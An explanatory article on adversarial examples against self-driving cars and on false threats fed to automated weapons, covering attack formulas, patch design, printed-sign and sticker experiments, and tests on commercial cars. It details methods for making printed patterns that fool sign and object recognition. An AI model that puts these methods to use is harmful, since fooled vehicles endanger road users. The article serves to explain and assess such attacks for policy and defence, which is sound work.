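# How printed images and crafted network traffic can mislead self-driving cars and automated weapons

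## The two scenarios and the machines involved

Self-driving cars and automated weapons act on input from their sensors and data links, often faster than a person could check it. Anyone who controls part of that input can push the machine toward a wrong action without touching its software. In road vehicles, researchers study this mostly through adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately made or altered so that a trained model gets them wrong. Military and security analysts worry about a related problem, in which false messages or data packets lead a weapon to answer an attack that nobody has launched.

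In the car scenario, someone sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign at a crossroads. A human driver sees a stop sign with some stickers on it, but a self-driving car's camera software labels it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and the car does not slow down. A printed pattern that causes this kind of error is called an adversarial patch. The example of the misread sign comes from Andrew Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn also lists safeguards that might still prevent a crash: a laser or radar sensor that detects crossing traffic, a standing instruction never to cross a blind intersection at speed, or a person at the wheel.

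In the weapon scenario, software on a military network watches for attacks and has authority to strike back. An adversary sends it crafted network traffic, meaning packets or messages composed to mislead the receiving system. The traffic looks like the start of an attack from a third country, and the software retaliates against that country before any officer has looked at the evidence. In a variant, an air-defence battery receives reports over a data link of an aircraft that does not exist, and fires. The apparent attack and the nonexistent aircraft are both false threats, a term that also covers a real attack blamed on the wrong party. Spoofing is sending a signal or message that falsely appears to come from a real source or to describe a real object.

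Researchers have come close to the car scenario on a real vehicle. Lohn recounts a video, published in 2019 by the Chinese company Tencent, in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla veer. The weapon scenario has no comparable public demonstration and rests largely on testimony, such as the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden's 2014 account of MonsterMind, a US programme for automatic cyber retaliation.

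### From sensor to action

Both machines sense, recognise, track, decide and act, in that order. In a car, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data. Recognition software draws a box around each object in the camera image and attaches a label and a confidence score. Tracking software links successive detections of the same object into a running record called a track. Planning software uses the tracks to predict where each object is heading and to choose a path, and control units steer, accelerate and brake the car to follow it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, points out that each stage relies on the previous stage being correct. A wrong label early on can therefore cause a collision or sudden braking on an empty road.

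A weapon follows the same order. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes how Israel's Iron Dome finds objects by radar and then uses features such as their direction and speed to decide whether they are viable targets. A cyber defence system takes in data packets instead of radar echoes. It uses an intrusion detection system for recognition, which is software that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks like an attack.

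The two deceptions can enter this chain at different points. The camera records a printed pattern accurately, and the error arises at the recognition step. Crafted packets sent to an intrusion detection system also cause errors at that step. But a message that reports a finished track, with an aircraft type, position and heading, enters at the tracking step and bypasses the earlier steps. Unless the receiving weapon has its own sensor pointed at the same patch of sky, it has no image or echo to compare with the message, so a better recognition model would not help.

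Research on cars has concentrated on the first stage of the chain, sensor input. Khan and colleagues count 41 of their 48 studies as manipulating raw sensor input, seven as attacking the processing algorithms, and six as attacking the step that merges data from several sensors (a study can fall under more than one heading).

### Trained networks and written rules

Engineers can make a computer recognise something either by writing a rule or by training a neural network. A rule might be "raise the alarm if one address fails to log in ten times in a minute", and anyone who reads it knows what it will do. Nobody has found a comparable rule for recognising a stop sign in rain, at an angle and half behind a branch, so engineers train a neural network to do it.

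A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. According to Lohn, machine learning models in general have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the parameters until the network produces the right labels. Nobody enters a definition of a stop sign. The finished network responds to whatever patterns the examples had in common, which may include a large red area and the shapes of four letters, but may also include patterns no person would have picked.

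Marcus Comiter, in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), attributes this weakness to the limited number of training pictures. They show stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but they can't cover the endless alterations an attacker could make. A network that does very well on ordinary signs may therefore give an arbitrary answer on an altered one. To show how easily this can happen, Lohn made a series of changes to a photograph of Healy Hall, a landmark building at Georgetown, that a person would struggle to notice. A common image recognition network had reasonably labelled the original a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence, but it labelled the altered version a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence.

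That was a digital file fed straight into the network. A printed pattern has to still work despite distance, viewing angle, changing light and the camera's effect on the image. Attackers use numerical optimisation to find one that does.

Crafted traffic can mislead systems that do not use a neural network. The login rule above responds to forged login failures as it does to real ones, because it does not check who sent them. Much of the danger of false threats would remain if every weapon ran on hand-written code, though a trained network's errors are harder to explain afterwards because its workings are opaque.

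### Kinds of attack

A hiding attack makes a system miss something that is there, and an appearing attack makes it perceive something that is not. The altered stop sign combines the two, because the system misses the stop sign and sees a speed limit sign instead. Khan and colleagues use the term "target attack" for a sign misread as a specific other sign. Against a weapon, a hiding attack lets a real missile or intruder through, and an appearing attack produces a false threat. Comiter describes a slower use of the appearing attack, in which the attacker sets off false alarms until the operators stop trusting the system and take it offline, and the real threat follows.

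Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can use them to compute which changes will mislead it. A black-box attacker knows neither. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes the usual substitutes for this knowledge. The attacker can send the system many inputs and observe its outputs, or build a stand-in model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the design but not the parameters. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume white-box knowledge. The camera is therefore the more practical target for an outsider.

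A black-box attacker can become a white-box one by obtaining the model. Companies and researchers publish many models openly, and thieves can copy a model like any other file. Comiter notes that in war, an enemy can also obtain a model by capturing a drone that carries it on board.

These attacks differ from breaking into a computer network, where an intruder changes the software or stored data. They leave the software intact and give it input that it misinterprets, so a search for intruders on the victim's machine may find nothing. Some attacks involve both, however. Lohn describes how an attacker might break into a drone manufacturer to steal the model, then use it to design a pattern for the drone's camera. An attacker may also need to break into a closed military data link before sending false messages over it. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from,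 is a separate method that neither scenario requires.

### What the human can still stop

How far a deception gets depends partly on whether a person stands between the decision and the act. For cars, the standard scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and has six levels:

- Level 0: the person drives, and the car at most warns or briefly intervenes.
- Level 1: the car handles either steering or speed.
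- Level 2: the car handles both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under set conditions, and the person must take over on request.
- Level 4: the car needs nobody to take over, within a defined area or set of conditions.
- Level 5: the car drives anywhere a person could.

If a car misreads a stop sign, an attentive driver can correct the mistake at level 2, but a level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel has only its other sensors and built-in rules to correct it.

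The usual scale of autonomy for weapons has three levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them based on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention once someone has activated it.

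The veto can be of little use. *Warfare* gives Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx as examples of systems that may permit human control but react far faster than any person can. A car's driver can also see the real sign through the windscreen, while a weapon's operator may lack any such direct view. If the operator's screen shows a false track, the operator is seeing the same false data as the weapon.

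The labels also don't settle what a given weapon does. *Warfare* equates "semi-autonomous" with a human on the loop, while the Pentagon's directive equates it with a human in the loop. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that the three phrases are not agreed legal categories. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the company's chief executive as saying that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The same analysis traces the technical capacity for full autonomy back to Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s. A change of policy could remove the human from some weapons without any change to the machine.

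The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. This matters for the weapon scenario because the directive therefore does not cover software that retaliates across a network. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

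### Four combinations

Pictures and traffic can each mislead either machine, which gives four cases. The public evidence for them is very uneven.

| | Car | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Printed picture** | Many published experiments, mostly on recorded data or in simulators, with some tests on real vehicles | Mostly inference from the similarity between military and civilian computer vision |
| **Crafted traffic** | Academic studies of forged sensor data in systems where vehicles share what they detect | Testimony and official concern, with little that outsiders can check |

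Evidence is limited even for the best-documented case. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies covering every kind of sensor, but only 15 include real-world testing, and fewer still test in varied weather and light. The inference in the weapons column is reasonable within limits, since *Warfare* describes the underlying vision technology in cars and weapons as very similar, though the training data may differ. But we can't work out an attack's success rate from that similarity, and armies have good reason not to publish one. The lack of public evidence is therefore a poor guide to how well these weapons would resist attack.

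### How the worry entered policy writing

Two reports brought the subject to a policy audience. Comiter's, from 2019, opens with a scenario in which a terrorist needs only electrical tape and walking shoes. A few pieces of tape make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light, and doing this at the largest intersections paralyses a city. No such attack had happened. The one fatal crash Comiter cites, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, involved no attacker, but he argues that a deliberate attack would produce the same kind of failure. He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for payment card security and mandatory for government and high-risk private uses.

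Lohn's primer followed in December 2020 and is the more careful of the two, because Lohn also considers what else in the car could catch the error after a sign is misread. He judged that defenders were losing and that new defences might give them only a short advantage. He expected robustness to come mainly from the design of the whole system, through redundant components and chances for a person to intervene. He concluded that governments should weigh the risk of using machine learning in such systems case by case, and did not call for a ban. He also doubted that the United States would often gain by mounting such attacks itself.

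In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office raised a more pointed version of this concern in published questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The office asked whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents so that the United States would lose its basing and overflight rights abroad.

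## How a printed picture is made to fool a vision model

Researchers knew how to make adversarial examples from digital images by 2014. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed examples could still fool a classifier when photographed almost head-on with a phone. A pattern on a road sign must also work as the viewing distance and angle change. Researchers didn't achieve this until 2017 and 2018, and their tests covered a narrow range of conditions.

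### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the weakness with simple arithmetic, starting from a linear classifier, the simplest kind of trained model. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a label. In an image, each input is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

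Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, and its weights have an average size of 0.5, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change is one percent of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice, and it raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 on average. Together, the 1,000 changes raise the score by 5, which is enough to move it from −2 to +3. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, that raises the probability of a yes from about 12 percent to about 95 percent.

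In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. More inputs make the shift larger without making any single change more visible. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the same calculation gives a shift of about 15.

Random noise does much less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. In the example, random changes of 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.16. A model can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against a deliberate pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that a network trained on noisy images still misread 86 to 90 percent of their adversarial examples, about the same as a network without that training.

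A deep network has many layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near any given image it behaves like a single weighted sum, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The weights are replaced by the gradient, a list of numbers giving how much the network's error would grow if each input rose slightly. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every input by ε in whichever direction increases the error. In digital tests on handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, a linear classifier misread 99.9 percent of the images. A deeper network misread 89.4 percent, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. People can still read digits altered by that much.

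Researchers still dispute how much of the effect linearity explains. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which they did not, and in which the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in networks with random weights. Both results can be true, because a network's output can bend many times along a path and still slope the same way overall. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so the proof answers only part of the question. *The Outline of Deception*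 (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no explanation is widely accepted. The worked example is therefore best treated as a good approximation.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

The fast gradient sign method takes one step. Stronger attacks take many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time, and treat the task as an optimisation problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, give the standard form:

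> maximise log P(y | x′), while keeping the distance between x′ and x below ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and P(y | x′) is the probability the network assigns to that label. The logarithm makes the calculation easier without changing which image is best. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead minimise the probability of the right one. This is easier, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable.

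Attackers often replace the fixed limit on the change with a penalty on its size. They then minimise the size of the change, multiplied by a weight λ, plus a loss that shrinks as the network moves toward the wrong label. Raising λ makes the pattern less visible but also less likely to fool the network.

All of this requires the gradient. A white-box attacker can compute it directly, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it or take it from a stand-in model.

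### What printing adds

In a digital attack, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel that reaches the network, but on a road, the attacker controls only the surface of an object. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the frame and its angle changes, so the pattern falls on different pixels from one frame to the next. The weather and the time of day change the pattern's brightness. Software then shrinks or enlarges the image of the sign to the size the network expects, which blurs fine detail.

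Cameras and printers also degrade the pattern. A camera adds noise and cannot register very faint differences, so a pattern too subtle for a person to see may also be too subtle for the camera. Printers can produce only some colours, and reproduce even those with some error. Digital methods usually alter the whole image, including the trees and sky behind a sign, but a printed attack cannot change that background.

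*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) describes an unresolved dispute over whether these obstacles could be overcome. Lu and colleagues had printed altered road signs and concluded that the signs stopped fooling the model when the distance and angle changed. Athalye and Sutskever had reported that more sophisticated algorithms could produce printed images that still worked when the camera moved. The two groups disagreed largely because Lu and colleagues had tested algorithms that did not account for a moving camera.

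### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues' solution was to build the distortions into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one image that works on average across a whole range of viewing conditions:

> maximise the average, over distortions t drawn from T, of: log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

The symbol t stands for one random distortion, such as a slight rotation with some darkening and noise. T is the full range of distortions the attacker expects, and t(x′) is the altered image as the network would receive it. The P term rewards images that the network mislabels after distortion. The d term penalises visible differences from the original, measured in a colour scale designed to match human perception. No computer can average over every possible distortion, so the program draws a new random sample at each step and adjusts the image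 in the direction that most improves the result across that sample.

Athalye and colleagues first tested this digitally on 1,000 photographs, applying 1,000 random distortions to each altered version. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4 percent of the time on average.

They then 3D-printed two objects, adding camera noise, lighting and colour errors in printing to the range of distortions, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong object in 16, and correctly in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in ten. The test used small objects and no vehicle, but it showed that an adversarial example could survive a change of viewpoint.

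Athalye and colleagues found that the image has to be changed more for the attack to withstand a wider range of distortions. A pattern for a road sign has to withstand a very wide range, so it is usually visible, and attackers try to make it look harmless.

### Robust Physical Perturbations and the stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the idea to real road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, searches for a pattern δ that minimises:

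> λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + the average, over images xᵢ, of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y )

The terms work as follows:

- **M** is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image. Multiplying the pattern by the mask erases it everywhere except in the chosen area. This keeps the pattern on the sign, and the attacker can shape the area to look like graffiti or stickers.
- **λ‖M·δ‖** penalises the size of the change inside the mask.
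- **NPS**, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products. A colour that exactly matches a printable one has a distance of zero to it, so its product is zero and it costs nothing.
- **J** is the loss, which is small when the network f gives the wrong label y. The program averages it over many images xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ shifts and turns the pattern to fit the sign's position in each.

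The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs at different distances and angles and in different light, as well as digitally altered ones. Eykholt and colleagues argued that purely synthetic distortions, as in Athalye's method, may miss physical effects. They also found that the mask's position mattered, and chose it by first letting the pattern spread over the whole sign and seeing where it concentrated.

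The researchers trained two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN was trained to recognize 17 common types of American sign and labelled 91 percent of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and scored 95.7 percent. The white-box attacks aimed to make LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as a 45 speed limit sign and GTSRB-CNN classify it as an 80 limit. One attack used a full-size poster of a stop sign with faint alterations, made to cover a real sign. The others used stickers that looked like abstract art or graffiti.

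In the laboratory tests, the team photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. They reported the share of photographs or frames in which the network chose the intended wrong label.

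| Pattern and network | Laboratory photographs | Drive-by video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Art stickers, LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 66.67% | Not tested |
| Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The misread stop sign in Lohn's scenario matches the LISA-CNN result. The experiment showed that stickers could fool a classifier looking at signs filmed from a moving car, but it left out much of what a self-driving car does. The team cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a car's software has to find the sign first. When they repeated the art-sticker test with partly random cropping, the share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70 percent for LISA-CNN and 60 percent for GTSRB-CNN, although the networks still gave some wrong label in at least 90 percent of cases.

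With the art stickers, LISA-CNN's confidence in the speed limit label was only 37 to 79 percent across the 15 laboratory positions, so software that ignored low-confidence labels would have discarded some of these readings. However, Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, which would not help much against an attack that succeeds in 85 percent of them. Both networks were small research models from 2017, and tests on commercial cars came later.

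### Logos that a car reads as signs

The stop-sign attack alters an existing sign, but *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can also start from something that is not a traffic sign. A classifier trained only on traffic signs will assign one of its sign labels to any image, including a company logo. Normally this causes little trouble, because the confidence tends to be low and the label changes as the car moves, so the software can treat the object as a false detection. The attack makes the wrong label stable and confident. A person still sees a logo, but the software detects a traffic sign, which makes this an appearing attack.

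Sitawarin and colleagues used a form of expectation over transformation that randomly varied perspective, brightness and image size, and they used a mask to keep the pattern on the logo. They also made "custom signs", blank coloured discs on which the optimiser filled in a shape or a phrase. Unlike the stop-sign team, they used an automatic detector, which searched each frame for circles and passed them to a classifier trained to recognise 43 German signs.

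In digital tests on 140 altered logos, the classifier gave 85.71 percent of them the sign label the team intended. The rate was 65.07 percent under simulated changes of viewpoint and light. For the road tests, the team chose the two designs of each type that had done best in simulation, printed them as 30-inch posters and mounted them on a pole. They drove past at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. They also tested the attacks on a second network that they had not used to design them.

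| Type of sign | Digital, second network | Drive-by, original network | Drive-by, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logo | 14.28% | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Custom sign | 3.33% | 96.51% | 97.71% |
| Altered traffic sign | 7.14% | 92.82% | 96.68% |

The digital column gives rates as a share of images, and the drive-by columns give them as a share of only those video frames in which the detector found a sign. The drive-by rates therefore give little indication of how often a passing car would detect the object.

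Only 3.33 percent of custom signs fooled the second network digitally, but the rate in the drive-by test was 97.71 percent. Much of the gap arises because the digital figure covers every design, while the drive-by figure covers only the best one. A typical pattern therefore transfers badly to an unknown model, but an attacker can make many patterns and needs only one that transfers well. The two networks had also learned from the same pictures, which someone attacking a commercial car's system could not count on.

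Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that work without knowledge of the model. They used lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when tilted. At the right height, such a sign can show the driver one traffic sign and the car's camera another. In indoor tests from 1.9 metres, the classifier labelled three such signs correctly for each camera height. The network correctly classifies the image the camera captures, so the sign is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and a more robust network would not prevent the attack.

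### Why one pattern fools several models

Transfer matters because few attackers will have the exact model inside a particular car. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by extending their linear argument. A change only has to point broadly in the direction of the gradient and be large enough, so adversarial examples fill wide regions of the space of images rather than isolated points. Since models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, a change that pushes one model toward a wrong answer will often push another in the same direction.

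They tested this digitally by making adversarial images of digits for a deep network and giving them to two other models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, their answers matched 84.6 percent of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3 percent. These results fit their explanation, though they acknowledged that it does not account for every shared mistake.

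If models share some weaknesses, an attacker can look for them by designing one pattern against several models at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, did this with object detectors, which find and label objects. They designed a patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, adjusting how much each one counted during the search, and then tested it on a third, SSD. The patch goes on an object such as a car or a person, mainly to hide it from detectors.

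Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by the drop in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. In digital tests on a standard collection of photographs, SSD scored between 52 and 57 with a plain white, grey or random-noise patch, and 32.08 with an adversarial patch designed without SSD. The researchers compared it with these other patches because any patch can lower the score by covering part of the object. When they designed the patch using both SSD and YOLOv5, SSD's score fell to 21. Measured against the white patch, the patch designed without SSD had about two thirds of the effect of the one designed with it.

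The same study gives much weaker evidence for physical attacks. Zhu and colleagues placed the patch on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and photographed printed copies indoors and outdoors. They describe the attack as consistently successful but give example images rather than a success rate.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports much stronger transfer between models that turn camera images directly into driving commands. A patch designed on one version of a research model scored 100 percent on one of the paper's measures of attack success against two other versions. The test was meant to represent a car whose firmware has changed since the attacker obtained a copy. The result suggests that a software update may not stop an attack. It is weaker evidence that an attack would transfer between cars from different makers, because the versions all used the same type of network to process images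 and differed mainly in the later stages that choose the driving action. The models were also built for research in simulated driving, so the result is not evidence of how a printed patch would perform on a road.

### Patterns that look like part of the sign

A sticker across the middle of a stop sign may fool a camera, but it may also prompt someone to report the sign. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by confining the pattern to the edge of the sign, where drivers rarely look. The pattern covered less than 10 percent of the image on average and matched the sign's colours and texture. Ji and colleagues tested the pattern on the sign classifiers GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

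In digital white-box tests on 265 images, the best success rates ranged from 80 to 92 percent, depending on the classifier. Transferred digitally to other classifiers, the patterns succeeded at most 74 percent of the time. Ji and colleagues then printed the patterns that had transferred best from GTSRB-CNN on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The attack succeeded in 78.3 percent of photographs on GTSRB-CNN itself, 51.7 percent on ResNet50, 46.7 percent on ResNet18 and 43.3 percent on MobileNetV3.

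The printed tests took place at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and success fell as the distance grew. Because the printed signs were small, 1.5 metres corresponds to only five or six metres from a full-size stop sign, where a car should already be stopping. None of the tests involved driving past the signs. A discreet pattern survived printing and fooled an unfamiliar classifier about half the time at close range, but a car has to read a sign from much further away.

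Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, disguised the pattern as ordinary damage. They trained an image generator on about 4,500 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, so it could add realistic rust, cracks, fading and dirt to a clean sign. The generator represents each style of damage as a list of numbers. Using only the classifier's confidence scores, the attack makes random changes to that list, keeps those that most reduce confidence in the right label, and stops when the classifier gets the sign wrong.

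The researchers tested eight classifiers on two sets of signs. Five were convolutional networks, the older standard design for vision, and three were vision transformers, a newer design. In digital tests, the attack succeeded on an average of 91.41 percent of images in the first set and 93.32 percent in the second, higher rates than rival attacks achieved with laser beams, shadows or reflected light. However, any wrong label counted as a success, and some classifiers already misread up to 17 percent of the clean signs in the first set.

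The damage was much less effective against classifiers it wasn't designed for. When Irshad and colleagues designed it for one classifier and tested it on the other seven, again digitally, its success rate averaged 45 to 64 percent on the first set of signs and 28 to 41 percent on the second, depending on which classifier it was designed for. Reflected light transferred slightly better in one comparison on the first set.

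The disguise worked fairly well on people. In a study with 32 participants, the fake damage scored 3.66 out of 5 for realism, against 4.17 for real signs and 1.66 for the shadow attack. But an attacker would still have to put the damage on a sign, since real weather will not produce a chosen pattern. Irshad and colleagues printed "50" speed limit signs with and without the damage and photographed them indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles. The classifier misread the damaged signs in their example photographs, which shows that the damage can fool a classifier after printing but not how often it would do so on a road.

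## What a misleading picture does to a whole car

Most of the experiments described so far counted errors in single images, but a car's camera takes about 20 images a second, and the software combines what it finds in them before it steers or brakes. A sticker that fools the recognition software in most images can therefore fail to change how the car drives. Fooling it in only a few images can be enough to make the car react to something that isn't there.

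### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

Tracking software filters out many brief errors. It usually opens a track only after the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and deletes the track only after the detector has missed the object for several in a row. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, needs four frames to open a track and six to delete one.

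Some cars also check the camera's findings against radar and lidar, or against a stored map that may already list the stop sign at a junction. Radar and lidar can confirm that a truck is blocking the lane, but they cannot read the number on a speed limit sign, so they help more when an attack hides an obstacle from the camera than when it alters a sign.

The effect of a patch also depends on the distance at which it works. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. If a patch hides a stop sign only when the car is 10 metres away, the car has already started braking. If the patch works only at 40 metres, the detector finds the sign as the car gets closer, and the car can still stop.

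Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the combined effect of tracking and timing on stop-sign attacks. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks, one of them a version of Robust Physical Perturbations, and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They ran the film through four standard detectors to measure how often each missed the sign at each distance. They then deleted stop-sign detections at those rates in a driving simulator and let the rest of the driving software respond. The simulated car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

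The strongest attack made the detector it targeted miss the stop sign in 71.2 percent of frames, averaged over all distances. Yet none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line in any run. The tracker always registered the sign before the car had to start braking.

The 71.2 percent average also overstates the attack's effect. It counts distances beyond about 20 metres as successes, although the detector, YOLOv2, could not find even an ordinary stop sign that far away. Between 5 and 20 metres, where detection decided whether the car stopped, YOLOv2 missed the altered sign in only 33.1 percent of frames.

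Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. A sign of width L at distance D appears s pixels wide, where s = fL/D and f is the camera's focal length. When the car approaches at a steady speed, D shrinks evenly, so the number of frames in which the sign is about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records the sign at about 50 pixels wide four times as often as at about 100 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had given every size equal weight. Wang and colleagues weighted each size by how often it appears and concentrated on the distances at which missing the sign still affects braking.

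| Attack and detector | Frames missed at critical distances, original | Frames missed at critical distances, redesigned | Runs across the stop line, original | Runs across the stop line, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations, YOLOv2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| Jia and colleagues' attack, YOLOv3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| Jia and colleagues' attack, YOLOv5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

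The 10 percent figure needed a further adjustment to the pattern. Each percentage of runs rests on ten simulated drives.

The finding that ordinary attacks had no effect on the drive does not hold under all settings. When the team varied the tracker's settings and the strength of braking at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18 percent of runs on average, and in half of runs under one combination with gentle braking. The redesigned attack caused them in about 98 percent of runs on average. When the pedestrian wore a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs with the original design and about 82 percent with the redesigned one. A tracker gives useful protection against attacks that work only intermittently, but much less against attacks planned with the tracker in mind.

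### The first tests on production cars

By 2019 researchers were testing altered signs on cars that people could buy. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported what they believed was the first successful attack with altered signs on a commercial sign-reading system. They worked for Harman International, a supplier of car electronics, and had no access to the system's inner workings. Instead, they extended Sitawarin and colleagues' method to design altered speed limit signs that fooled their own classifiers, and relied on the same signs fooling the car's system too. They kept the changes to shades of grey so that a driver might take them for wear or sun damage.

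The team expected fewer than 5 percent of the patterns to work on the car, so it screened them before printing any. It displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from different distances and angles, and ran the photographs through another classifier. About 100 patterns fooled that classifier in more than 90 percent of the views in which it could read the unaltered sign. The team picked some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

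Morgulis and colleagues drove past the printed signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel's Negev desert and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. Around 40 percent of the signs fooled the reader, and they did so in almost every lap. Some made it report the number the team intended. Others made it freeze for about a minute, which the team had not planned but counted as a success. The team counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

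The 40 percent is a share of carefully selected signs, so it does not give the chance that an arbitrary altered sign would fool this car. The experiment measured only the sign reader's output and did not show a dangerous manoeuvre. It showed that an outsider with a good screening method could find patterns that reliably fooled the sign reader in a moving car.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined Tesla's Autopilot in the same year. Schneier (2019) reproduces the lab's summary of three results in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. In one, the researchers broke into Autopilot's computer, took control of it and steered the car remotely. The other two required only misleading input. Patterns on an electronic display in front of the car set off the automatic windscreen wipers, and small stickers on the road misled the car into the oncoming lane.

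The stickers were an appearing attack on lane recognition, because the software mistook them for a lane marking. Unlike a misread speed limit, a false lane directly affects steering. However, Morgulis and colleagues noted that Tencent had not yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. The video of the swerving car is consistent with this if the demonstration took place away from traffic. Tesla replied that a driver could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, which assumes that the driver is watching the road.

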